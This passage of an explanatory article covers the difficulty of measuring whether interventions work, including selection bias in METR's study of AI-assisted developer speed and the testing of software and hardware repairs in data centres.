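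Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 20% of the total time. If the developer keeps 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps out of the experiment, the remaining 70 tasks take 700 hours without AI and 650 with it, a saving of about 7%. The experiment would correctly estimate the saving for the tasks it includes but greatly underestimate it for the developer's work as a whole.

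Another problem was that some developers were less likely to finish a task after METR assigned them to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers dropped the longest ones, the remaining tasks without AI were easier than those with it, which would also hide some of AI's benefit. METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate how much AI sped these developers up. It is considering assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would reduce how much developers pick and choose tasks, but it could drive away even more of those who rely on AI.

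Time is also an incomplete measure of a repair. Some participants told METR that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

### Where repairs are easier to check than treatments

Software allows an exception to the rule that nobody ever sees both outcomes of one case. If a program crashes whenever a user leaves the date blank, an engineer can run one copy with the proposed fix and another without it, on the same input. If only the unfixed copy crashes, the fix works for that input. The result can't be affected by differences between the cases or by anyone's reasons for choosing the fix.

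Engineers can also test a fix by undoing it. If the fault repeatedly returns when they remove the fix and disappears when they restore it, coincidence becomes an unlikely explanation. A mechanic can do something similar by putting the old part back. Wen and colleagues note that many faults disappear when a technician simply removes a part and reconnects it, so if the machine still works with the old part, the new one was probably unnecessary.

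These checks work best when the fault appears every time. Suppose a fault shows up in one test out of five. After a useless repair, the machine still has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the chance that it passes every test falls below 5% only after 14 tests (0.8¹⁴ = 4.4%).

Testing a repair for a rare failure requires many machines. If one machine in 1,000 fails each month and the repair halves that rate, the sample-size formula used earlier for the Kenyan trial gives about 47,000 machines in each group for a one-month experiment. Few companies besides the largest cloud providers have that many similar machines, but companies with fewer can run the experiment for longer.

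Some damage also goes unrecorded or appears late. *Orchestrating Cross-Layer Anomaly Detection and Mitigation to Address Gray Failures* describes cloud servers that run badly enough to affect customers while the monitoring system detects no fault. A repair that turned a complete failure into one of these "gray" failures would look like a success. A reboot can clear the symptoms of a hardware fault for a few days, so Deoxys stops relying on reboots for a server that keeps failing.

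Repairs can also interact. Wen and colleagues describe machines with both memory errors and a slow internal connection. The old rules called for repairs to both, but the faulty memory was causing the slow connection, so replacing the memory was enough. If a technician replaces both parts and the machine passes, the unnecessary repair gets as much credit as the necessary one. If two parts really are faulty and the technician replaces them one at a time, the first repair counts as a failure because the machine still doesn't pass. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the repair histories HardwareDx learns from contain both errors. Testing every combination of repairs would separate their effects, but each round of tests takes the machine out of service for many hours.
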